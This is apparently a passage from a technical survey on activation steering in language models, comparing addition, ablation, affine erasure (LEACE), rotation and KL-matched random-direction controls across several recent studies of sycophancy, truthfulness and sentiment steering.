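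The choice of reference text affects the result. The average over all prompts in the example is 3.4, because 10% of them have the feature. Setting c = 3.4 makes the behaviour rate 16.8% on every prompt, which raises it on the 90% of prompts that lack the feature. The average KL falls to 0.131 nats. Setting c to the overall mean gives the smallest mean square coefficient, but it also makes the average coefficient zero. The small-edit formula therefore predicts no change in the overall behaviour rate here, and the exact change is a drop of only 2.7 points.

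Marshall and colleagues take c from examples without the behaviour and then add a chosen amount back. Writing r for the difference between the average state with the behaviour and the average without it, and c for the component of the "without" average along u, their edit is

h → h − (u·h)u + cu + αr

With α = 0, the edit sets the component to the average it has when the behaviour is absent, and with α = 1, to the average it has when the behaviour is present. In activation addition, by contrast, α = 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the final component depends on its starting value.

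In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) describe many steering methods as multiplying each coordinate of the hidden state by a slope and adding a constant. The same description works for the component z along u.

| Operator | New component | Slope | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation addition | z + α | 1 | α |
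| Weak ablation | (1 − λ)z | 1 − λ | 0 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine ablation | c | 0 | c |
| Reflection | −z | −1 | 0 |

A slope of 1 keeps the spread of the components, and a slope of 0 removes it. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a constant shift can overshoot or undershoot when two kinds of text have different spreads. They measured different spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B. Their method fits both the slope and the constant to samples of the two kinds of text.

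Affine ablation brings back the earlier problem with matching on neutral prompts. If c is right, the coefficient on those prompts is close to zero, so the matched addition is too.

### Affine erasure and correlated features

Even after subtracting the right average, the component along u may carry information about other things. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived an edit that accounts for this. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that makes the class averages equal with the smallest mean squared change.

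For a concept with two classes, a little algebra puts LEACE in the form h → h + a(h)u, where u is the mean-difference direction and

a(h) = −uᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

Here μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. LEACE moves states along the same line as directional ablation but measures the concept differently. It subtracts μ first, then uses Σ⁻¹ to discount other features' contributions to the component along u. If μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, the coefficient reduces to −u·h, and LEACE becomes directional ablation. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove this special case as a corollary in *MidSteer*.

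To see what the covariance does, let x and y each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the hidden state be (x, x + y), where y is the concept to erase. The class averages differ only in the second coordinate, so u = (0, 1). Ablation gives (x, 0), which erases both y and the copy of x in that coordinate. LEACE subtracts only y and gives (x, x). Both edits make the class averages equal, but ablation's mean squared change is 2 and LEACE's is 1.

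Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product, not just ordinary distance. The small-edit KL formula has this form if G, the matrix that gives the output's sensitivity, is the same at every hidden state. LEACE would then also cause the least KL of any small affine edit that makes the class averages equal. In real models G varies with the prompt, so this result is only a rough guide to which edit causes the least KL.

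Erasers can differ greatly in practice. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of seven models, once with LEACE and once with an orthogonal projection called SAL, which has no constant term and no correction for correlated features. They measured how badly the edited models predicted text, in bits per byte.

| Model | Unedited | Random projection | LEACE | SAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
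| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

After SAL, every model did worse than guessing tokens by frequency alone, which would give a loss of 2.90 bits on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. Both methods make the class averages equal, but SAL did far more damage. An experimenter with only the SAL results would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. The methods differ in both the constant term and the covariance correction, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

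When Belrose and colleagues edited several layers, they fitted each edit on hidden states that the earlier edits had already changed. The same caution applies to c in affine ablation, because once an edit at layer 10 has shifted the hidden states at layer 20, an average from the unedited model may no longer describe ordinary text there.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't erase every trace of a concept, because a linear score can still rank members of the two groups differently. Suppose one group always scores 0, and the other scores −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a member of the first group scores higher than a member of the second two-thirds of the time. The layers above an edit are non-linear and could use this difference.

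### What normalization does to an edited state

Most current language models normalize the hidden state before each block in a layer and again before computing the logits. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The logits therefore depend on the final hidden state's direction but not on its length.

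Both operators change the length of h as well as its angle to u. Normalization then rescales every component, including those the edit left unchanged. For example, a hidden state with a component of 3 along u and 4 orthogonal to u has length 5. The table shows each edited state rescaled to length 5 to illustrate the effect of normalization.

| Edit | Length before rescaling | Cosine with u | Along u, rescaled | Orthogonal part, rescaled |
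| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| Ablation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Addition, α = 3 | 7.21 | 0.83 | 4.16 | 2.77 |
| Addition, α = 12 | 15.52 | 0.97 | 4.83 | 1.29 |
| Addition, α = −6 | 5 | −0.60 | −3 | 4 |

After normalization, ablation enlarges the rest of the state, by 25% in this case. In general, the factor is 1/√(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between h and u. For a cosine of 0.1 it is only 1.005, so the effect matters only when much of h lies along u. A strong positive addition shrinks the rest of the state instead. Going from α = 3 to α = 12 adds only 0.67 to the normalized component along u, but it cuts the orthogonal part by more than half.

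The operators also respond differently to the length of the original hidden state h. Doubling h doubles its component along u, so ablation removes twice as much and the normalized result is the same. A fixed addition has less effect on a longer state. With α = 3, the state above goes from a cosine of 0.60 to 0.83, but a state twice as long reaches only 0.75. For a small addition just before the final normalization, doubling the length cuts the KL to a quarter. Matching KL on prompts with short hidden states would therefore not match it on prompts with long ones. Unlike plain ablation, affine ablation with a fixed c depends on length, because c doesn't grow with h.

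At an intermediate layer, the length of the hidden state also affects how much later blocks change its direction. Each later block takes a normalized copy of the state as input but adds its output to the unnormalized state. If an edit has made that state longer, an update of the same size turns it by a smaller angle.

### Separating the angle from the length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much each effect contributes, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers trained on hidden states rescaled to length 1 detected the concepts about as well as classifiers trained on the original states, while classifiers trained only on the length did little better than chance. The direction of the hidden state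 therefore carries almost all the information about these concepts.

They then compared six ways of steering along the same mean-difference direction, editing every token at a layer three-quarters of the way up:

- ordinary addition with a fixed α;
- addition with a fixed α, followed by rescaling to the original length;
- matched addition, which chooses α for each token so that the edited state reaches a target cosine γ with u;
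- rotation to the target cosine γ, keeping the original length;
- rotation by a fixed angle towards u, keeping the original length;
- rotation to the target cosine, followed by multiplying the length by a factor β.

The targets were cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the methods with a fixed strength, Aparin and Gaintseva tuned the strength until the average cosine equalled the target.

Rotation to a target cosine had the highest task score for steering, even at γ = 0.5, while matched addition had the best text quality. At high γ, rotation raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) far more than matched addition did, and it lost more accuracy on a general knowledge test. Both methods give each token's hidden state exactly the same direction, so the difference must come from its length. Matched addition leaves the part of h orthogonal to u unchanged, which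 determines how much longer the state becomes. For a state initially orthogonal to u, the length grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at γ = 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. Rotation keeps the length constant by shrinking the orthogonal part.

Varying β tested the effect of length alone. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while task scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The largest β tested was the best at this γ, so the best value may be higher. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for information other than the steered concept. But they also found that rescaling the state to its original length after ordinary addition made little difference at any strength. This fits their explanation less well, because rescaling removes the same kind of extra room.

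The spread of angles across tokens also mattered. Addition with rescaling and rotation by a fixed angle both preserve the hidden state's length, and Aparin and Gaintseva matched their average cosine. The rotation still caused much higher perplexity at large strengths. Two methods with the same average cosine can distribute the change differently across hidden states, as can two methods with the same average KL.

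Matched addition is the same as directional ablation when γ = 0, because the α that brings the cosine to zero is −u·h. The experiment did not include ablation among its six methods, and its smallest target was 0.1, so the results don't extend directly to ablation. Matching the angle also doesn't ensure that the KL matches. Two states can point in the same direction at this layer and still give different outputs, because later updates turn the shorter one further.

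### Choosing the least disruptive edit at a given angle

All six methods stay in the plane that contains h and u. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, also fix the length and the final cosine with u, but let the edit leave that plane if doing so disturbs other features less. Their method, COAST, chooses the edited state x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀM(x − h)

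where M is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. This makes movement expensive in directions where ordinary hidden states are large. Because M equals the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, it also penalises changes along the component that all hidden states share. If every direction were equally expensive, the solution would be plain rotation in the plane of h and u. The same holds if the expense is uniform across the directions orthogonal to u.

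M is large in directions where hidden states are large, whereas the matrix G from the KL formula is large in directions the output is sensitive to. Hidden states can vary a lot along a direction that the later layers barely pass on to the output, in which case COAST would avoid a movement that adds almost no KL.

Nguyen and colleagues found that their measure of damage correlated strongly with accuracy on Qwen 2.5 14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the data points came from two methods at many strengths, and stronger steering would tend to raise any measure of damage and lower accuracy. The comparison with plain rotation is a better test of M, because both methods aim for the same angles and keep the length unchanged. The table averages over steering strengths.

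| Model | Perplexity, rotation | Perplexity, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.60 | 6.53 | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.67 | 5.56 | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 2.80 | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.15 | 2.15 | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The weighting improved perplexity by 2% at most and changed average accuracy by about a third of a point, up or down. It helped most consistently on school mathematics problems, where COAST beat plain rotation by 0.3 to 2.3 points on all four models, though the test had only 100 questions. The gap between COAST and ordinary addition was much larger, up to 20% in accuracy for the same steering success. Plain rotation performs almost as well as COAST, so most of that gap probably comes from controlling the angle and length rather than from the weighting.

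## Experiments at matched KL divergence

No known experiment compares addition with ablation at equal KL divergence. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use only addition and vary the direction. They show how much behaviour can differ between two edits that change the output distribution equally on a chosen set of prompts. They also show how much of a steering effect comes from disturbing the model at all, rather than from the specific direction, which matters for any comparison of operators.

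### One learned direction against 960 others

Luo and colleagues tested a mean-difference direction meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, to the tokens after the prompt, and measured the difference between the logits of two opposed answers on 128 questions. At a KL of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, adding the direction raised this difference by 4.23 on average. Adding the opposite direction at the same KL lowered it by 3.90.

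To find out how much of the effect was specific to this direction, they compared it with 960 others. Each had its own coefficient, which kept its KL in the same range. The directions came from three families of 320:

- isotropic directions, drawn at random from the whole space of hidden states;
- PCA-subspace directions, which are random mixtures of the hidden states' first eight PCA directions;
- sign-randomised directions, which repeat the mean-difference calculation after flipping the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half.

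| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions with a larger effect than the learned one | Standard deviation of cosine with the learned direction | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.0094 |
| PCA subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.0094 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 | 0.0156 |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, and the learned direction's average effect met it against the first two families but not the third.

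The researchers also compared results on the questions where steering worked worst, using the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes in score. For the learned direction this was −1.50, so steering moved the score the wrong way by at least 1.5 on at least seven questions. By this measure, the learned direction showed no significant advantage over any of the three families, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. This is only weak evidence that no advantage exists, because the researchers had not established how small an advantage the test could detect. The negative changes are consistent with the earlier point that a constant α can move some prompts the wrong way.

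The learned direction failed against sign-randomised directions because flipping signs doesn't remove a direction that the pairs share. If every pair had the same difference d, any mixture of +d and −d that didn't cancel completely would still lie along d, and scaling it to the required KL would restore the full effect or reverse it. All four sign-randomised directions that beat the learned one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they pointed almost the same way.

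For real pairs, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where d_i is the difference for pair i, u is the learned direction and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A is 0.61 here, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't make the randomised directions less aligned. In simulations for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Losing to a few sign-randomised directions is therefore poor evidence that unrelated directions work as well.

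In a separate experiment with 999 directions per family, a direction for continuing English text in French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for making text less toxic passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. None of these results would still pass if the assumption that each pair's sign was equally likely to be positive or negative were slightly wrong.

### How much of the effect comes from alignment

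After the main tests, Luo and colleagues reconstructed all 960 directions from a saved random seed and grouped them by their cosine with the learned direction. The group with an average cosine of 0.30 had an effect of 3.07, or 73% of the learned direction's. Isotropic directions, with cosines close to zero, averaged 1.12, or 26.5%.

The small-edit formula doesn't explain the 1.12. Under that formula, reversing a direction reverses its effect. An isotropic direction is as likely as its opposite, so the average effect should be near zero. An effect that stays positive whichever way the direction points must come from terms the formula leaves out.

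The published group averages are enough to roughly separate the two effects. For groups with cosines c and −c, the part that reverses with the direction is half the difference between their average effects, and the one-sided part is half the sum.

| Size of cosine | Effect, positive cosine | Effect, negative cosine | Reversing part | One-sided part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
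| 0.49 | 3.60 | −0.70 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| 0.89 | 4.13 | −3.40 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The reversing part grows almost in proportion to the cosine, as the small-edit formula predicts for directions to which the output is about equally sensitive. The one-sided part is largest for weakly aligned directions. If the same proportion holds at a cosine of 0.30, alignment accounts for about 1.2 of the 3.07 and the one-sided part accounts for the rest. In that case, the 73% figure greatly overstates how much of the learned direction's effect these directions reproduce through alignment. The split is approximate because each group mixes directions from different families.

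Luo and colleagues found a similar result in another experiment, where they built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score and matched their KL as before. The effect rose from 1.70 at a cosine of 0.02 to 4.27 at 0.20, so ten times the alignment gave only 2.5 times the effect. A straight line through the results at 0.02 and 0.03 reaches 1.10 at a cosine of zero, almost the same as the isotropic average. The learned direction had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient and an effect of 4.23, slightly above the value of about 3.95 expected from the constructed directions at that cosine.

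It is unclear why the push is one-sided. The unedited model may give the agreeable answer a higher probability on these questions, in which case any disturbance that brings the answers' probabilities closer together would raise the score. In the pairs used to compute the direction, the answer that disagreed with the user always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". If the test questions had the same format, a general shift towards "No" would also look like less sycophancy.

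### Whether the effect carries over to new data

The effect was much weaker when Luo and colleagues repeated the audit on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with 512 examples for computing directions and 1,024 for testing. In Qwen3-14B, the learned direction raised the score by 0.37 and its opposite lowered it by 0.90, but accuracy did not change as expected in either case. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed both the score and accuracy tests. In Gemma 3 27B, the learned direction moved the score the wrong way by 0.13.

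They then tested the Qwen and DeepSeek directions on 64 science facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored each model in two ways, by its choice between complete answers and by the probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for the correct fact when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as expected if the direction makes the model disagree with users in general. The exception was Qwen's choice between complete answers, where accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1% even though the score rose.

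Human raters found that, in free text, steering made DeepSeek give correct facts to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, and Qwen 2 points more often. A large shift in logits at matched KL can therefore leave a model's answers almost unchanged.

### Seven behaviours in four models

Raj tested more behaviours and models, with fewer random directions for each. For each behaviour, Raj used validation questions to choose a layer, then chose two coefficients between −2 and 2, one to strengthen the behaviour and one to weaken it. Each coefficient had the largest effect of any value that kept accuracy losses on three general benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This produced 109 distinct operating points, which Raj froze before testing them on new questions.

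The gain at each operating point is the change in the probability of the behaviour's answer, positive when the change is in the intended direction. The mean gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones. Each operating point had 20 random directions for each kind of match.

| Model | Operating points | Mean gain, learned | Mean gain, random at equal KL | Learned gain above 97.5th percentile of random, equal length | Same, equal KL |
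| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 0.014 | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | 0.000 | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 0.001 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 0.001 | 100% | 83.3% |

With only 20 random directions, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest random gain, so Raj treats these shares as descriptive. Raj also tested label-shuffled directions, which are built the same way as Luo and colleagues' sign-randomised family but match the learned direction's length. The learned direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile for these directions at 72.5% of the operating points. This share may be lower, again, because shuffling does not remove all the alignment.

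Raj's gains held up better on new questions than Luo and colleagues' gains did, but the new questions came from the same datasets as the old ones. When Raj computed sycophancy directions from one subject area and tested them on another, the effect shrank. In the nine cases with a clear effect in the original area, the median gain in the other area was 46.5% as large.

### Why the random controls gave different averages

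The random directions of Luo and colleagues produced about a quarter of the learned effect, while Raj's produced almost none. One likely reason is that Raj averages over operating points meant to strengthen a behaviour and ones meant to weaken it. If every random edit raised the probability of the behaviour by 0.05, the score on Raj's measure would be 0.05 when the aim was to strengthen the behaviour and −0.05 when the aim was to weaken it. With equal numbers of each, the average would be zero. Luo and colleagues measured movement towards a single answer, so a consistent shift in one direction would not cancel out.

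Raj's free-text results include an example of such a push, though with learned directions. An AI judge rated hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used a learned direction to steer three models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions, then applied a random direction that produced the same KL divergence on neutral text. On questions where the model had given a wrong answer that it seldom repeated when sampled again, the learned direction increased "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 30 in Qwen3.5 9B and 18 in Gemma 3 12B. The random direction increased them by 7, 9 and 1 points, respectively. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that uncertain answers change under any perturbation.

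The two sets of controls differ in other ways too. Raj averages over seven behaviours, whose one-sided pushes may have different signs, and measures a probability, which changes little when the model is nearly certain. Luo and colleagues measure one behaviour in logits, which can still change freely in that case. Their KL was always about 0.1 nats over 16 tokens, whereas Raj matched the KL that each learned edit caused at a single token.

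Comparing addition with ablation would require random-direction controls for both operators. If adding a random vector makes the model less sycophantic but ablating a random direction doesn't, addition will appear stronger for reasons unrelated to the learned direction.

### Why matching length is not enough

Random controls also depend on which quantity the researcher matches. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight models could report edits to their own hidden states, and found that they could not tell edited runs from unedited ones. To separate noticing a particular edit from noticing damage in general, Ferrara needed a random disturbance of equal impact.

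Ferrara argues that a random direction matched to the targeted edit by length is too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the directions that carry features, so at equal length it does less damage and makes the targeted edit look more distinctive than it is. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that the output is sensitive to only about 1% of the dimensions. Raj's controls also support the argument. Across all four models, the learned direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of random directions at 96% of operating points when Raj matched length, but at 84% when matching KL.

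Ferrara matched the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. To compute it, one averages the edited and unedited distributions, takes the KL divergence of each from that average, and averages the two results. Unlike KL, it doesn't depend on the order of the distributions, and it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For small edits it is a quarter of the KL divergence.

The match was close for Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.231 for the random direction and 0.234 for the targeted edit. For Mistral 7B, the random direction caused a shift of 0.080, about 40% above the target of 0.057. The controls for the other six models used random directions of length 1, so they have the weakness that Ferrara criticises. Qwen's value is a third of the maximum, so these edits are too large for the small-edit formulas.

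The targeted edits in Ferrara's framework can zero, rescale or replace a hidden state, while the controls apply a random direction. Researchers can therefore match different kinds of edits by measured divergence, and could use the same search to find an addition that matches a given ablation. Ferrara measured the models' reports about themselves, so the results don't show whether addition or ablation would change behaviour more.

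### Equal KL on neutral prompts can hide unequal change elsewhere

A small KL on neutral prompts doesn't limit the change on target prompts. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have all the probability between them. Raising one answer's logit relative to the other's by 4.23, the shift Luo and colleagues measured, increases its probability from 50% to 98.6%. The KL divergence is 1.44 nats, about 14 times the KL on neutral prompts. The true figure for their questions could be higher or lower, depending on how likely each answer was before the edit.

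This gap can appear even with addition, which uses the same coefficient on both sets of prompts. Ablation's coefficient varies between them, so its gap could be quite different.

The result of a matched comparison can also depend on the chosen KL value. Luo and colleagues found that KL grew with the square of the coefficient, as the formula predicts, but the behavioural effect per unit of √KL changed with strength. So an operator that has the larger effect at 0.01 nats may not have the larger effect at 0.1. Sadeghi and Becker tested for this by repeating their comparison of directions at KL values from a quarter to four times the original, and the best directions stayed in the same part of their range.

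### Comparisons that change the operator

Sadeghi and Becker also came closest to comparing operators at matched KL. Their main experiments added a vector whose length was a fixed fraction of the hidden state's. In a supplementary experiment, they instead rotated the hidden state towards the direction without changing its length. They scaled the angle by a gate between 0 and 1, which was near 1 for hidden states that pointed away from the direction and 0 for those that already pointed clearly towards it. They compared results at the KL that addition had caused on 200 neutral sentences, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

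Each operator's effects are reported relative to its own effect along the mean-difference direction, so the results can't show whether addition or rotation changed behaviour more. The choice of operator did affect which directions looked best. On truthfulness questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best direction beat the mean difference by 1% with addition and by 73% with rotation. In Qwen3.5 9B, the margins were 10% and 40%.

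The gate may account for part of this. In Llama, the gate averaged 0.43 on the truthfulness questions and 0.21 on neutral sentences for one direction between the mean difference and a direction suited to detecting truthfulness. For the mean difference, the averages were 0.64 and 0.57. After matching on neutral text, the intermediate direction therefore acted about twice as strongly on the questions as on the neutral sentences, while the mean difference acted only slightly more strongly. A rotation without the gate would have separated the two causes, but Sadeghi and Becker did not run one.

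For sentiment, the match often failed. The gate stayed mostly closed in Llama and Qwen, and for most directions even rotations of up to 40 degrees produced less KL divergence than the target. Ablation could have the same problem if neutral text has almost no component along u.

Other comparisons of operators match something other than KL or report results across a range of strengths. Nguyen and colleagues set their rotation methods to the same range of angles but gave addition a separate range of coefficients, from −10 to 10. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods by plotting the strength of the target concept against side effects on language quality, general abilities and safety. Plotting a range of strengths avoids relying on a single match, but the 23 methods did not include directional ablation.

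*AxBench* (2025) compared addition with clamping for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states into a large set of features. Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value, as affine ablation does with a component, but *AxBench* used it to induce concepts rather than remove them. Clamping scored worse than addition on average, but improved markedly between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. The comparison did not match KL divergence, so the difference in scores could arise because one method shifted the output distribution more than the other.

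*Thinking Leakage* (2026) comes closer to comparing additive steering with directional ablation. It studied reasoning that leaks into a model's answers when its thinking mode is off, and compared subtracting a constant along a direction with clamping the component along that direction to a reference value at every token. At the same dose, subtraction removed more of the markers of leaked reasoning and caused fewer degenerate repetitions, but it also lowered accuracy more. The paper attributes the clamp's weaker result to its removal of variation between tokens.

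If equal dose means an equal average shift along the direction, the two edits probably differed in KL. The clamp's shift varies from token to token, which gives it the larger KL if all tokens are equally sensitive. Matching KL would then require a stronger subtraction. That would probably widen subtraction's advantage over the clamp in removing leaked reasoning, but it could also cause more repetitions and reduce accuracy further.

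## Experiments on how the direction is estimated: PCA, mean difference and probes

Researchers usually find a direction with PCA, the mean difference or a linear probe, and matching KL lets them compare directions fairly whichever method they used. These methods often give different directions for the same hidden states, and the direction that detects a behaviour best is usually not the one that changes it most.

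### What each method optimises

All of the methods start from hidden states at one layer. Most also need each state to be labelled positive if its text shows the behaviour and negative if it doesn't. The states often come in pairs that share a prompt.

*PCA of the hidden states* ignores the labels. It subtracts the average state, computes the covariance matrix Σ of what remains, and finds the unit vector u that maximises uᵀΣu, the variance along u. Anything that differs between texts can cause this variance, including topic and length, so the direction may have nothing to do with the behaviour. PCA also can't choose between u and −u, because the variance along both is the same, so a researcher needs labels to tell which one strengthens the behaviour.

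*PCA of paired differences* subtracts the negative state from the positive one in each pair, which cancels whatever the two texts share. Without centring, it then finds the unit vector u with the largest average (d_i·u)², where d_i is the difference for pair i. This keeps any difference common to all pairs. With centring, it first subtracts the average difference, then finds the direction along which the differences vary most.

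*The mean difference*, Δμ, is the average positive state minus the average negative state. It is the direction along which the two averages are furthest apart, regardless of how widely the states spread around them.

*A covariance-adjusted probe*, also called Fisher's linear discriminant, accounts for that spread. It maximises the squared gap between the class averages divided by the variance within each class, which gives a direction proportional to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix. A probe trained by logistic regression has the same ideal direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

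### A two-dimensional example

The four pairs below come from two topics. Changing the topic moves a state along (1, 1), while changing the behaviour moves it along (1, 0), with some variation between pairs.

| Pair | Topic | Positive | Negative | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| 2 | A | (5, 2) | (1, 4) | (4, −2) |
| 3 | B | (−1, −2) | (−5, −4) | (4, 2) |
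| 4 | B | (−1, −4) | (−5, −2) | (4, −2) |

The next table gives the direction each method finds and how well that direction detects the behaviour, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random positive state has a larger component along the direction than a random negative one. A direction that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

| Method | Direction | Angle from mean difference | AUROC |
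| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.75 |
| PCA of differences, not centred | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.75 |
| PCA of differences, centred | (0, 1) | 90° | 0.50 |
| PCA of all states | (0.76, 0.65) | 40° | 0.75 |
| Probe | (0.74, −0.67) | −42° | 1.00 |

PCA on all states gives a direction tilted towards the topic, which causes most of the variance. The probe's direction tilts away from the topic because the second coordinate mostly reflects the topic, and subtracting some of it from the first coordinate removes most of the topic's influence and separates the classes completely.

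Centring makes PCA of differences fail here because every difference has the same first coordinate. If the differences were instead (2, 1), (2, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1), the first coordinate, which is the strength of the behaviour, would vary most, and centred PCA would give (1, 0) again. Centring also does little harm if the researcher reverses the subtraction in a random half of the pairs, because the average difference is then close to zero.

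None of this determines which direction steers best, because that depends on the layers above the edit. If G and the behaviour's gradient ∇s are the same at every hidden state, the small-edit formulas imply that the best direction for addition at a fixed KL is proportional to G⁻¹∇s. The probe's formula looks similar, but it gives less weight to directions along which hidden states vary more, while the KL limit gives less weight to those that affect the output more. Because of this difference, a direction can detect the behaviour very well but steer it poorly.

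### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction is close to the probe. As λ grows, the identity matrix outweighs the covariance and the direction approaches the mean difference. Some λ above zero is necessary anyway, because a Σ_W estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ as well as the mean difference itself.

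They applied this to truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, at a layer 44% of the way up each model. They measured detection by AUROC on held-out answers and reviews. For steering, they added each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at a fixed KL divergence on neutral text. The truthfulness score was the change in log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. The sentiment score was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

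Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. In Gemma, the mean difference barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) but still steered the model.

How much this mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect at the same KL, and no direction beat the mean difference by 10% or more. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction chosen on one part of the test data beat the mean difference by 27% to 56% on another part.

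A simple calculation explains much of the truthfulness result. It assumes that only the part of an edit along the mean difference changes the behaviour. A direction's relative effect is then its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much further the KL limit lets it move the hidden state. Directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit let them move the hidden state only 1.3 to 1.5 times as far. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the calculation predicts 33% of the mean difference's effect in Qwen, where the measured figure was 25%. It also predicts 33% in Gemma, but the measured figure was 64%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this gap to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that is useful for neither detection nor steering, which lowers every direction's cosine with the mean difference.

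The probe is a rule for reading the concept from a state, while the mean difference is how the state changes when the concept does. Multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix of all the states gives the mean difference, up to scale. In the two-dimensional example, the covariance matrix has rows (13, 9) and (9, 10), and it turns the probe (10, −9) into (49, 0), a multiple of the mean difference.

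### How far the result holds

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The best steering directions and the best probes were each a range of directions with no detectable difference in performance, and the two ranges overlapped in five combinations. The count also overstates the independent evidence, since all 60 combinations come from three models and two datasets.

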